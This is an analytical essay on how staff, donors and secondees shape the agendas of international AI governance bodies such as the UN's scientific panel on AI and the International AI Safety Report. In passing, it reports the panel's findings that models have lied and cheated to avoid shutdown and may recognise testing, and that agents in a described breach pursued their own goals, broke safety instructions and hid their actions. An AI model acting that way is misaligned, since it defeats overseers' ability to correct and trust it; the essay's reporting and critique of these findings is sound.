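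The comparison used three groups. In one, the lead state had raised its attention to AI, and in another it had not. The control group consisted of 24 organisations whose work was remote from AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources. Liu estimated this equation for the first two groups:

share of new work = organisation effect + quarter effect + β × (in the group and after the release)

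The organisation effect removes lasting differences between organisations, such as a bank and a railway agency. The quarter effect removes changes that affected everyone at the same time. β is then the group's change minus the control group's change. If a group's share rose from 10 to 36 per cent while the control group's rose from 5 to 7 per cent, β would be 26 − 2 = 24 percentage points.

Liu made similar comparisons around the 2015 Paris climate talks and the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's victory lowered the priority the United States gave to climate but left the problem unchanged.

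| Event | Organisations | Estimated change in share of new work, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | Lead state raised its attention to AI | Telecommunications and AI: up 23.7 points |
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | Lead state did not | No significant change |
| Paris climate talks, 2015 | Lead state raised its attention to climate | Climate: up 27.5 points |
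| Paris climate talks, 2015 | Lead state did not | No significant change |
| US election, 2016 | US-led development bodies | Climate: down 26.1 points |
| US election, 2016 | All US-led bodies | Climate: down 8.6 points, not statistically significant |

Liu tested whether governments had caused these changes directly by paying for them, linking the adverts to 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to a particular purpose. Liu could do this for 90 organisations, and only for climate work. More climate money in one year did not predict more climate hiring in any of the next three years, and one of the four measures of earmarking was negatively related to hiring.

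Liu concludes that managers acted on their own initiative, doing what they expected the lead state to favour. The money test supports this but does not rule out quieter pressure, such as a remark from an ambassador. It could also miss a donor who paid for a post in the same year the organisation advertised it.

### Problems with the AI result

Liu's data contain too few jobs specifically about AI to analyse on their own. Even after ChatGPT's release, they make up a small fraction of one per cent of new work. Liu therefore merged them with telecommunications, which includes internet policy and postal services, arguing that organisations might respond to AI with broader digital work. Most of the 23.7-point rise must be digital work that the adverts did not describe as AI. The model also missed about a quarter of the AI jobs in a test set, though it didn't label any other jobs as AI.

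The result also depends on Liu's judgement that the United States, China and Indonesia had not become more interested in governing AI internationally, although all three mentioned AI in their speeches. Liu's reasons were that the United States preferred domestic and voluntary rules, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia stressed redistribution to developing countries.

These readings are defensible, but they determine how the most important organisations are classified. The UN, the World Bank and the IMF are all in the group whose lead state did not raise its attention. If Liu had taken the American speeches at face value, they would have been in the other group, and the contrast between the groups might have shrunk or vanished. Liu's reason for reclassifying Indonesia is a bigger problem for the study of AI agendas. Redistribution to developing countries is close to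 the development-and-access framing, so the method counts one kind of interest in AI as a lack of interest.

Nearly all of the 48 organisations that expanded are European, and many are EU agencies such as the European Banking Authority. The EU was writing several digital laws in those years, including its AI Act, which could have created work for its agencies whatever their staff wanted. Liu found the same result after removing the European Commission, but the EU agencies remained in the group. Germany has the largest economy in the EU, so the group also reflects the interests of far fewer than 48 lead states. That makes the result less certain than one would expect from 48 organisations.

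ITU and UNESCO, which help staff the UN's AI work, are in the group that did not expand. ITU is unusual in that group because telecommunications was already its main business.

Liu also collected adverts for only about 16 months after ChatGPT's release, stopping in March 2024, well before the UN created its AI Panel. Using a different method with no control group, Liu estimated an immediate rise of 10.7 to 27.8 points, depending on which quarters were included. The lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

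The climate results have weaknesses too. Only four organisations served as controls for the Paris comparison. The fall after the 2016 election is relative to bodies with other lead states, so part of it could be an increase in those bodies' climate work. Liu describes the Asian Development Bank as a channel for Japanese climate policy, but the rule that assigns lead states by the size of their economy counts it as US-led.

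The study's main limitation is that its method does not separate safety work from access work. Adverts for someone to test models for dangerous abilities and for someone to teach ministries to use chatbots would both count as AI, so a body could replace all its testers with trainers without changing its score. The study provides reasonable evidence that managers adjust hiring to the interests of powerful members, but the size of the effect is doubtful, and measuring how bodies frame AI would require a separate count.

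### A UN short of cash

Lead states now have to exert their influence at a UN that is short of money. The General Assembly's budget authorizes the Secretariat to spend, but the cash arrives only when member states pay their dues. In October 2025 the Secretary-General warned of a "race to bankruptcy" and proposed a budget for 2026 with 18.8 per cent fewer posts than in 2025, as UN News (2025) reported. The Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion, slightly larger than he had proposed. The UN cut about 2,900 positions on 1 January 2026, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026).

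The cuts did not solve the problem of late payment. At one point in 2026, members owed $2.8 billion, including $2.04 billion from the United States, according to a United Nations account of a budget committee meeting. In July the UN's controller said the regular budget had no cash beyond August unless more money came in.

The Assembly gave some relief by suspending for four years a rule that required the UN to return unspent money to governments even when it had never received that money. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) quotes the controller's estimate that the rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of the 2026 total.

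By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General's plan for 2027 would abolish some senior posts, downgrade 14 others and move more jobs to cheaper cities, with Nairobi gaining the most. Officials who move to Nairobi may see more of how people use AI in places with poor internet connections, but they will be further from the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

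A cash shortage can change an agenda without anyone deciding to change it. In 2025 the Secretary-General said that "vacancies do not correspond to a strategic priority" and that people had left and there was no money to replace them. In a small AI office, one unfilled post could end work on a subject.

According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Warns Unpaid Dues Near $1.6 Billion, As Budget Cuts Deepen*, diplomats from some governments also complained that the proposed cuts fell more heavily on junior and support staff than on senior posts, and proportionally harder on development programmes. Cuts to development staff would remove some of the officials most likely to argue for access. Cuts to junior posts would make it harder to bring in people who have recently worked with advanced models. These effects push in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

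The United States is the UN's largest contributor and wants it to do less. In September 2026 a State Department spokesman said the administration was pressing for a budget cut of more than $1 billion and had identified 4,000 positions that could be cut (IANS, *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, 2026). If Liu is right, we should expect managers to avoid subjects that Washington considers outside the UN's core work. But an office that expects little American support whatever it does has less to lose by ignoring Washington's wishes, and more reason to please governments and foundations that might fund it.

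### Offices that live on gifts

The UN's AI work began with voluntary money. ODET's predecessor, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, according to the budget advisory committee's report in the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The European Union gave about 34 per cent, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Gates Foundation together gave about 30 per cent. The rest came from governments and other public bodies, and none came from AI companies.

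In November 2024 the envoy's office had 11 positions, two of them vacant. Three of the nine people in post were junior professional officers. With so few staff, the office could lose a whole line of work if it lost one donor.

The Secretary-General wanted to make the new office more secure by moving six existing posts to the regular budget and creating ten more, including a director, two policy researchers and staff to coordinate with other UN agencies. The advisory committee accepted the six transfers but advised against all the new posts until the UN had mapped what its other bodies already did. The General Assembly's budget committee followed that advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

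Governments thus gave the office a small permanent core and left it to find money for most of its growth. Officials told the committee that the office would draw up a strategy for raising voluntary funds. Secretary-General Guterres asked for more regular-budget money for the office in his first budget proposal for 2026, but replaced that proposal with a much smaller one after the cash shortage worsened. In early 2026 a journalist asked how a system with no money would support the UN's AI Panel "within existing resources". Guterres replied, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest. Governments and a foundation have since given money to the Panel, so he was partly right.

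Donors probably have more influence over what an office with six regular posts can take on than Liu's earmarking result might suggest. Liu studied established organisations, most of which could move their own staff to a new subject, while an office with six posts has few people to move.

Suppose a foundation gives such an office 18 months of funding for a team of four. After about a year, the team will be writing its next application and describing its work in terms that the foundation's staff use. If the foundation cares about digital inclusion, a project on testing models may become a project on testing them in African languages. This could be a better project, but the donor's interests will have shaped it without anyone giving an order. A donor worried about catastrophic risk could shift projects toward that concern in the same way.

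### Do borrowed staff stay loyal to their employer?

An office with little money can also grow by taking staff on secondment. This raises the worry that secondees will favour an outside employer, who may control their salary and next promotion. Researchers have been able to ask secondees about this at the European Commission, which has taken in many officials on loan from national governments.

In *The Compound Machinery of Government*, Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008) used a survey and interviews to study these seconded experts. Most behaved much like the Commission's other officials. Their departments, their expertise and the Commission's goals guided their work more than their home governments did. This fits the view that officials' posts, colleagues and daily tasks affect their behaviour more than who pays their salaries.

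Murdoch and Geys (2012), in *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both?*, raised the possibility that secondees behave like loyal Commission officials out of self-interest, for example to gain useful contacts or a chance of a permanent job. In that case, their loyalty might change if their career prospects changed.

Both studies rely on what secondees say about themselves, and few people would admit to working secretly for their home ministry. The Commission is also an unusually favourable setting because it is large, has a strong identity, and surrounds its secondees with permanent colleagues. An AI secretariat of a dozen people, half of them on loan, would have a much less established culture for newcomers to adopt.

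Secondees can shift an agenda even if they are completely loyal to the body they join, because the lender chooses whom to offer. A government worried about losing control of AI will offer model testers, and one that wants to sell cloud services abroad may offer experts in digital infrastructure. Rich countries can also spare more people, which is one reason developing countries at the UN have resisted the use of staff on loan.

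An AI safety institute is probably the best source of borrowed staff for work on frontier risk. Its experts have tested advanced models, and they will return to an employer that expects them to take the risks seriously. Companies know more about their own models, but a company's secondee might have to assess its products or a competitor's. A health ministry in a low-income country could supply equally valuable knowledge about access, but it may have nobody to spare.

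### The next employer

Many officials move on, often to another international body. Four of Liu's 14 interviewees had worked at more than one of the organisations in the study, including a specialist who had been at two development banks and the UN. Those who expect to move this way have reason to learn a subject that all these bodies want. AI is a good choice now, but a development bank is more likely to need someone who can design a training programme than someone who can test whether a model conceals its abilities.

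The best evidence that a future employer can influence present decisions comes from national offices. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners, many of whom later worked for law firms that apply for patents, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A report on AI governance rarely helps a single company as directly as a patent decision does. The comparison is closer for an official who evaluates a particular model or drafts a threshold that only a few companies would cross.

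An official who hopes to join a frontier laboratory might push frontier risk up the agenda, because expertise in the most advanced models would make him or her more employable. The same official might be less keen on disclosure rules that the laboratory opposes. A body could therefore focus heavily on catastrophic risk while proposing little that would constrain the companies. Strictness can also help a career, since a tester who finds a serious flaw in a model shows a skill that laboratories will pay for.

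Foundations and governments create similar incentives. An official who wants to work for a foundation that funds digital inclusion has a reason to run a successful skills project. One who expects to return to a foreign ministry will hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the minister. None of this requires dishonesty, because people tend to become interested in subjects that could help their careers.

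The AI secretariats are too new to have much record of where their staff go next. ODET dates only from the start of 2025. They may be more likely than most international bodies to lose staff to the companies they study, because those companies are also the most eager to hire people who understand advanced AI. An office that can offer only a one-year contract will find it hard to keep such people, even if they would rather stay.

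## The UN scientific panel on AI and the people who serve it

The UN's scientific panel on AI offers the first good chance to compare an AI body's staff with its output. Its July 2026 report ends with a list of the people who supported the work, with each person's function and employer. Since then, the panel has issued a much narrower brief on loss of control, and the Secretary-General has announced AI projects of his own.

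### How ODET got the job

In late 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of about 38 experts, to propose how countries could govern AI together. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes the proposals the group put to governments in March 2024: a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of risks, an annual high-level meeting on AI governance, a forum for harmonising technical standards, and a partnership to spread skills and technology in developing countries. A global fund would start with $10 billion. The group also asked for a "small, agile" AI office within the UN Secretariat to prepare all this.

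The United States told other governments in a confidential paper that any new panels or funds were premature. It suggested that existing agencies, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization on food security, could do more. Citing diplomats, Lynch reports a turf war between ITU and UNESCO and Amandeep Singh Gill, then the Secretary-General's technology envoy. ITU already ran an annual forum on AI and UNESCO had written ethical guidelines, and both argued that they were already doing what Gill proposed.

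Governments eventually accepted smaller versions of several of the ideas. A draft of the Global Digital Compact from spring 2024 cut the fund's starting target to $100 million. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in resolution 79/325. By then the envoy's office had become ODET, led by Gill.

Oweke describes UN entities competing for a shrinking pool of donor money by fighting over mandates, lobbying governments and interpreting procedure to suit themselves. This rivalry helps explain why, according to Oweke, governments did not want ODET to hold the Panel's secretariat.

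ODET got the coordinating role anyway. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution, which left the Secretary-General to arrange the support. He gave the job to ODET, an office in his own Secretariat, and ITU and UNESCO supplied some of the staff. He had this discretion because governments did not write their preference into the resolution in a way that ruled ODET out. Delegates from blocs other than Oweke's may remember the talks differently, though, and some may have been content with an arrangement that included each of the rival organisations.

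### The staff list

The list in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report contains 21 people, all from UN bodies.

| Function | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | ODET (its head) |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

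ODET supplied nine of the 21 people but none of the drafters or rapporteurs. Five of the nine raised money, organised logistics or handled publicity. On paper, this is close to what governments wanted, which was for ODET to run the operation and stay out of the content.

The three drafters work for the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution. According to a note under the list, they answer to the Panel on the substance and language of the text and to the university on administrative matters. They also have to keep to the secretariat's timetable and share their work with it, so ODET could follow the text as it developed, though it had no authority to change it. Answering to the Panel on substance protects the drafters from orders to alter a finding, but it protects them less from worries about their careers, because their contracts presumably depend on the university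 and not on the experts they write for.

United Nations University (2025) had already recommended in December 2025 that such panels stay independent, avoid prescribing policy, and use more social science, local knowledge and insights from companies without creating conflicts of interest. The Panel's approach matches much of this advice, but that does not show that the drafters brought the university's ideas with them, because the General Assembly had already told the Panel not to prescribe policy.

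The note doesn't mention the nine rapporteurs. A rapporteur usually records a group's discussions and turns them into a text the group can accept, which can take a good deal of judgement. Most of the nine came from organisations with their own AI programmes, and the report doesn't explain whether they answered to the Panel or to their employers while doing this work.

Telecommunications, ethics and human rights were well represented among these employers. Nobody on the list came from an AI safety institute or a government ministry trying to introduce AI in poor areas. An employer is only a rough guide to what somebody knows, and a UNESCO official may well have a doctorate in machine learning. But this gap is what one would expect in a secretariat recruited from UN agencies.

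The report says a lot about rights and culture, as it probably would if the rapporteurs' employers had influenced it. Human rights is one of the eight main findings, and two of the seven detailed chapters cover rights, democracy, culture and child safety. But the experts could easily have produced the same emphasis by themselves. Some specialise in these subjects, and co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, has warned about online disinformation for a decade. Staff and experts both favoured these subjects, so readers can't tell from the text which group had more influence.

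The tight schedule probably made the staff more important. Ressa said at the launch that the experts wrote the report together in about a month and a half. It has 386 references and covers subjects from crop forecasting to cyberattacks. The experts met almost entirely online, so a few people must have done much of the work of combining the chapters, though the chairs and working groups may have done a large share of it.

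The Panel Secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its job without donations from three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund. This is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's request to provide support within existing resources. The donations included money and in-kind help, which can mean anything from a meeting room to a person's time, and the report doesn't give amounts.

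### Which framing the report favours

The report's eight main findings can serve as a rough measure of its priorities. The table classifies each finding by the framing that fits most of its text, regardless of its heading.

| Main finding, shortened | Framing | What most of the text is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it | Frontier risk | Deceptive models and unreliable safety tests |
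| 2. Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models | Development and access | Who owns chips, computing power and models |
| 3. Inputs and outcomes are uneven across places and languages | Development and access | Neglected languages and unequal effects |
| 4. The AI divide is also about influence over development | Development and access | Infrastructure, talent and the capacity to govern |
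| 5. AI needs an enabling environment to be useful | Development and access | Conditions for success in clinics, schools and farming |
| 6. AI agents are a step change for governance | Frontier risk | Loss of control, cyberattacks and oversight |
| 7. AI can erode shared reality | Neither | Disinformation, persuasion and flattering chatbots |
| 8. AI is transforming human rights | Neither | Privacy, discrimination and harm to children |

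On this count, four findings fit development and access, two fit frontier risk and two fit neither.

Findings 1 and 6 were easy to classify. The Panel reports under finding 1 that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, that they may recognise when they are being tested, and that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own products. It concludes under finding 6 that current oversight cannot adequately manage the growing risk of losing control of AI agents. Only one of that finding's nine points covers benefits, such as automated laboratories that produce more than ten times as much data on new materials.

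The classification of Finding 2 is more debatable. Its main evidence is about ownership. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The finding counts as access here because the Panel then discusses the prices that dominant firms can charge and the dependence of countries that lag behind. Someone who sees concentrated power as a danger in itself could reasonably put it under neither category.

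Findings 3 to 5 deal with who benefits from AI and under what conditions. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Finding 4 also concerns safety. Models that anyone can download let a country keep sensitive data at home, but users can also remove the safeguards. The Panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build capacity, so even the findings on access allow for testing.

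Findings 7 and 8 mostly concern harm that is happening now, such as sexual images of children and chatbots that have encouraged vulnerable users to think about suicide. Finding 7 could count as frontier risk if one treats mass persuasion as a misuse of advanced AI, which would leave four findings on access and three on frontier risk. Moving finding 2 to "neither" instead would make it three to two, and both changes together would produce a tie. The four access findings fill about half of the chapter's pages.

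Some of the report's best examples fit both framings. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors could kill patients, and they happen partly because developers have little Tigrinya data. The Panel also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little data than in English.

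The Panel worded its findings on frontier risk more urgently than any of its findings on access, a difference the count does not reflect. The executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and the Panel writes that agentic AI "demands action". The report's web page describes its central warning as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Somebody who read only the web page would think frontier risk came first, although the full chapter contains more about access.

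### What the chairs and ODET's head said

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched the report on 1 July with a press release quoting both co-chairs, the Secretary-General and ODET's head. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm". Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Gill said, "AI will not close divides by itself", and warned that AI could widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems others had built without them in mind.

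This is the difference one would expect from research on staff. Both experts stressed danger, while the head of a UN office with a development mandate stressed unequal benefits. But the evidence is thin, because press officers often give speakers different themes so that a release covers the whole document. Gill's statement also fairly summarized half the findings.

The co-chairs' longer remarks were more mixed. According to an automated United Nations transcript, Ressa's three headlines were that the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed, but she then talked mainly about disinformation. Bengio connected the two framings. He argued that if AI's capabilities level off soon, other countries can catch up, which would limit the concentration of power. If capabilities keep growing exponentially, the gap between rich and poor countries will probably grow too.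 On this argument, a body concerned mostly with access still needs to know how fast the most advanced models are improving.

Ressa also said that the 40 people reached agreement by building towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This process could explain the report's balance without any influence from staff. Nobody seriously disputes that most of the world's computing power is in two countries, but experts do disagree about loss of control. A process that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts will tend to produce more pages on computing power than on loss of control.

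The Panel's experts cannot recommend policies. When a journalist asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, both co-chairs replied that this was not their role. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the work and make it harder to provide evidence, and that people who had seen this happen elsewhere had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He did not say who they were. Their advice affected the agenda, because the Panel can describe the absence of outside testing but must leave proposing a remedy to governments and UN officials.

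### What the Secretary-General announced in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July, less than a week after the launch. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, list four initiatives that Guterres announced there: a child safety pledge, a network for cooperation on building AI capacity, a Global Fund for AI, and an initiative on the transparency of AI's environmental effects. The network and the fund concern development and access. None of the four is mainly about catastrophic risk from frontier models, although the Panel had just reported that current safeguards could not manage that risk.

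These choices are probably better evidence of the UN Secretariat's priorities than the Panel's report, since the Secretary-General did not need 40 experts to agree on them. They fit the expectation that officials with a development background will think first of spreading skills and funding projects, but governments had asked for much the same thing. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February, China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. Bengio said at the launch that member states had asked the co-chairs many questions about the AI divide at a meeting with the General Assembly on 19 June. The Secretary-General may simply have been responding to these requests.

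He also had practical reasons to avoid frontier models. A capacity-building network can start with the countries that want to join, but testing the most advanced models requires cooperation from a few companies and the American and Chinese governments. The United States had opposed new UN bodies for AI even under the Biden administration, which was more open to international cooperation than its successor.

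Under finding 4 of its report, the Panel writes that financing from several kinds of donors, including the fund the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help". In a later chapter it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Both passages are cautious, but they come close to recommending measures that would give the UN more to do.

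Barnett and Finnemore would expect UN officials to favour such remedies, and 12 UN employees worked on the text as drafters or rapporteurs. But the experts may have reached these views on their own. The idea of a global fund had been public since 2024, and the UN is an obvious place for talks that should include every country. One would need to see earlier drafts or ask the people who wrote them to show that staff influenced these passages.

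Guterres leaves office after ten years as Secretary-General, and Hickok and colleagues want his successor to build on the four initiatives. They have a stake in the UN's work on AI because they work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that proposed an international AI panel to the advisory body in 2023. The new Secretary-General will also decide who runs ODET, which could change the Panel's support staff well before the members' three-year terms end.

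### The brief on loss of control

In its July report, the Panel said its thematic briefs would cover the environment, child safety, whether governance measures work, and sectors such as space, the courts and financial markets. Loss of control was not on the list, but the Panel had left room for urgent issues. The first brief came on 21 September and covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) dates the breach to between May and July.

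The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel concluded from the breach that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were lagging behind capabilities. It considered a second lesson more serious: current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Faster work on safeguards might not solve this problem, because agents that understand a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

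The Panel also thought that the challenge for governments was moving from AI models to AI agents, whose failures could spread across organisations and borders. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. This description could involve different officials, because the Security Council deals with collective security while development bodies deal with skills. Bengio attended the Council's meeting on AI two days after the brief came out.

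The brief is strong evidence against the simple prediction that a UN secretariat will pull its experts towards access. The Panel produced a document almost entirely about frontier risk within three months of a report that gave more space to access, and it had the same coordinating office and chairs for both. The experts evidently had enough freedom to change the subject. The secretariat could still have influenced the brief's timing, because the Panel published an "advance unedited version" in time for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders were in New York.

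Thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to Oweke. The Panel can therefore use them to react quickly to an incident, but a small group could also use them to change what the Panel is known for before most members or outside experts have had much time to object.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticised the Panel's choice of incident and its description of it. They thought the Panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure to align the model with human intentions, when it was also a failure of the company's oversight and of the environment in which the agents ran. In their view, this framing presents corporate misconduct as a technical problem and neglects legal liability, an established way to deal with such misconduct.

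The criticism is partly fair. The Panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it reviewed incident reporting, independent scrutiny and other practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. But it called the agents' goals the more serious concern, and a government that accepts this ranking may focus more on research into training methods than on making companies pay for the damage. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be careless with an agent that has learned to hide its actions, and that carelessness matters more as agents get better at hiding them.

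Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint about the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio compared the report's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU's AI Act and found that each revision gave less prominence to the people who design and build AI. The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio points out that elsewhere in the report the Panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, which people make.

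Busy committees often accept technical passages such as definitions with few changes, so staff could have considerable influence over this one. But the experts had professional reasons to word it this way, since computer scientists commonly talk about systems that learn and act. The wording affects both agendas, because if AI appears to act with no one behind it, a government may worry about controlling it or getting access to it and pay less attention to the firms that decide what to build.

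### The dispute over independence

Critics worry that companies, governments and UN staff could each influence the Panel. The evidence is different for each of them.

Oweke reports that four of the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that a civil-society coalition asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules before the Panel existed. According to the Panel's FAQ, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

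Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the public cannot see Panel members' declarations of interest. They compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can make members withdraw from a subject.

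Critics also question the Panel's evidence. The Panel warned against relying on companies' tests of their own models, but its claims about AI progress depend heavily on data from developers or people close to them. The problem is real but hard to solve, because companies are often the only ones who can examine their most capable models, and a panel that ignored their data would know very little about them.

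The Panel's independence from governments was contentious from the start. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel for giving administrative and governance guidance. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed any such link. When the Assembly appointed the members, the EU and Britain stressed independence, while Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

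Each expert has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, much as Article 100 requires of UN staff. Governments can't edit the Panel's findings, but they may still influence its choice of subjects. The Panel has said it will take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and is ready to take on new tasks from member states. A government that wants more work on access or on loss of control could therefore propose it openly in New York in May 2027.

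Criticism of the UN's own role centres on ODET. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat because ODET has its own policy mandate. They would also replace gifts from individual donors with pooled or ring-fenced money, so that nobody could link a government's contribution to a particular publication. Two months after this criticism, the September press release repeated the assurance in the Panel's FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

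That assurance rules out an official ordering a change, but not an official suggesting an outline, setting a deadline that leaves no time for a difficult section, or drawing the chairs' attention to one incident and not another. The earlier research on secretariats suggests that staff influence texts more often in these ways than by giving orders, though nobody has shown that ODET changed a finding.

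One of their complaints is that it is unclear why the Panel's July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less attention to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. The report only partly fits this description. It puts frontier risk first and uses its strongest language there, but it gives unequal access more findings and more pages.

Tucker and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on frontier risk reflects the research interests of prominent Panel members, and they don't attribute it to UN staff. Oweke worries about UN entities promoting their own mandates, which would more likely favour access. If both concerns are justified, the experts and the staff may be pushing the agenda in opposite directions.

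Some of the critics have connections to the Panel too. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended creating it, and the outlet that published the criticism, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear under the July article, whose authors want the Panel to make similar disclosures.

They also want the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings, its responses to expert feedback and an account of how it ranks subjects. The July report records a broad consensus and says that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not identify where members disagreed. Meeting summaries would help show whether the experts settled the order of the findings through debate or followed an outline that staff had prepared beforehand.

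## AI bodies with other hosts and other staff

The UN Panel takes its staff from UN agencies. Other AI bodies rely on a government testing institute, a regulator, an organisation of economists or a telecommunications union, and their work differs a good deal from the Panel's. Staffing can't explain all of the difference, because governments also gave these bodies different jobs.

### The International AI Safety Report

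At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Britain put the secretariat for the resulting International AI Safety Report in its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The second edition, published in February 2026, lists 14 secretariat staff (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nine work for the institute and five for Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. The report's Office of the Chair says in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that the secretariat provides "operational support".

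A separate team of 33 writers, chaired by Bengio, wrote the text. Eighteen work for universities or research institutes, 12 for think tanks and other small research organisations, one for a British government research agency and two for themselves. Most of the 12 focus on advanced AI, for example at Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. None of the writers came from a UN agency, a development bank or a health ministry, and nearly all their employers are in Europe or North America.

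Britain paid Mila £720,000, without inviting other bids, to recruit and pay the writers, designers and copy editors for the second edition. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *International Resource* (2025), Bengio, as chair, oversaw the report, settled its final scope, and selected the writers and senior advisers. The department thought it essential that the writers answer to him, and concluded that only a contract with "Yoshua's organisation" could ensure this.

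The UN Panel's drafters also answer to the experts on content, but a UN body employs them. The British arrangement gives officials less room to interfere, since a ministry does not pay the writers directly. But the writers depend heavily on one person, who can choose them and decide what they write about.

More than 30 countries and organisations support the report, but governments have limited influence over its text. They nominate members of an advisory panel that gives technical comments, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

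A secretariat inside one government is exposed to that government's reorganisations. Britain disbanded the institute's parent department in July 2026, and peers pressed ministers to clarify the funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). In September the Cabinet Office announced a vice-chair who would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). If the institute spends more time on national security, its staff may have less time for an international report, or may want the report to concentrate on security.

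### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the members as technical organisations. Government-paid staff at the institutes do the network's work, so its agenda depends on what the institutes can spare people for.

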